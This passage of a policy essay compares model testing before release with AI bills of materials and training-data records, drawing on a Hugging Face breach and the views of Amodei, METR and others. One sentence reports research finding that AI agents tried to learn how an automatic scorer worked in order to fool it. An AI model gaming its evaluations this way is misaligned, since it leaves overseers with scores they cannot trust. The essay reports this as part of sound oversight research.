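Amodei favours testing models before release. Help Net Security reports that when Nvidia and other companies defended open models after the breach, he replied that rigorous tests should determine whether such models raise risk.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Trail of Bits wrote in 2024 that practical tools for tracing data lineage were still years away. Friedman and Leiserson wrote in 2026 that several companies already sell some real form of AIBOM. Both may be right, since a tool can record the lineage a developer declares without being able to discover the rest. Another factual question is whether a better inventory would have shortened the response to the Hugging Face breach. The incident reports suggest it would have helped mainly with containment.

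The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. None of these groups claims that a list can predict behaviour, and METR's proposal doesn't depend on lists being useless. Friedman and Leiserson are mainly concerned with faulty or untrustworthy components, which a buyer can often look up by name. METR is concerned with behaviour that arises in training, where the first task is to find out what happened. For example, early accounts said that the agents wanted to steal answers, but after reading transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it.

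A regulator with a small budget could reasonably require suppliers to keep the records and use most of its staff time for tests and investigations. The records are easy for a developer to keep during training and hard to recreate later. Investigators need a record of which training runs and which data produced the model so that they can trace a behaviour to a particular run or repeat that run without part of its data.
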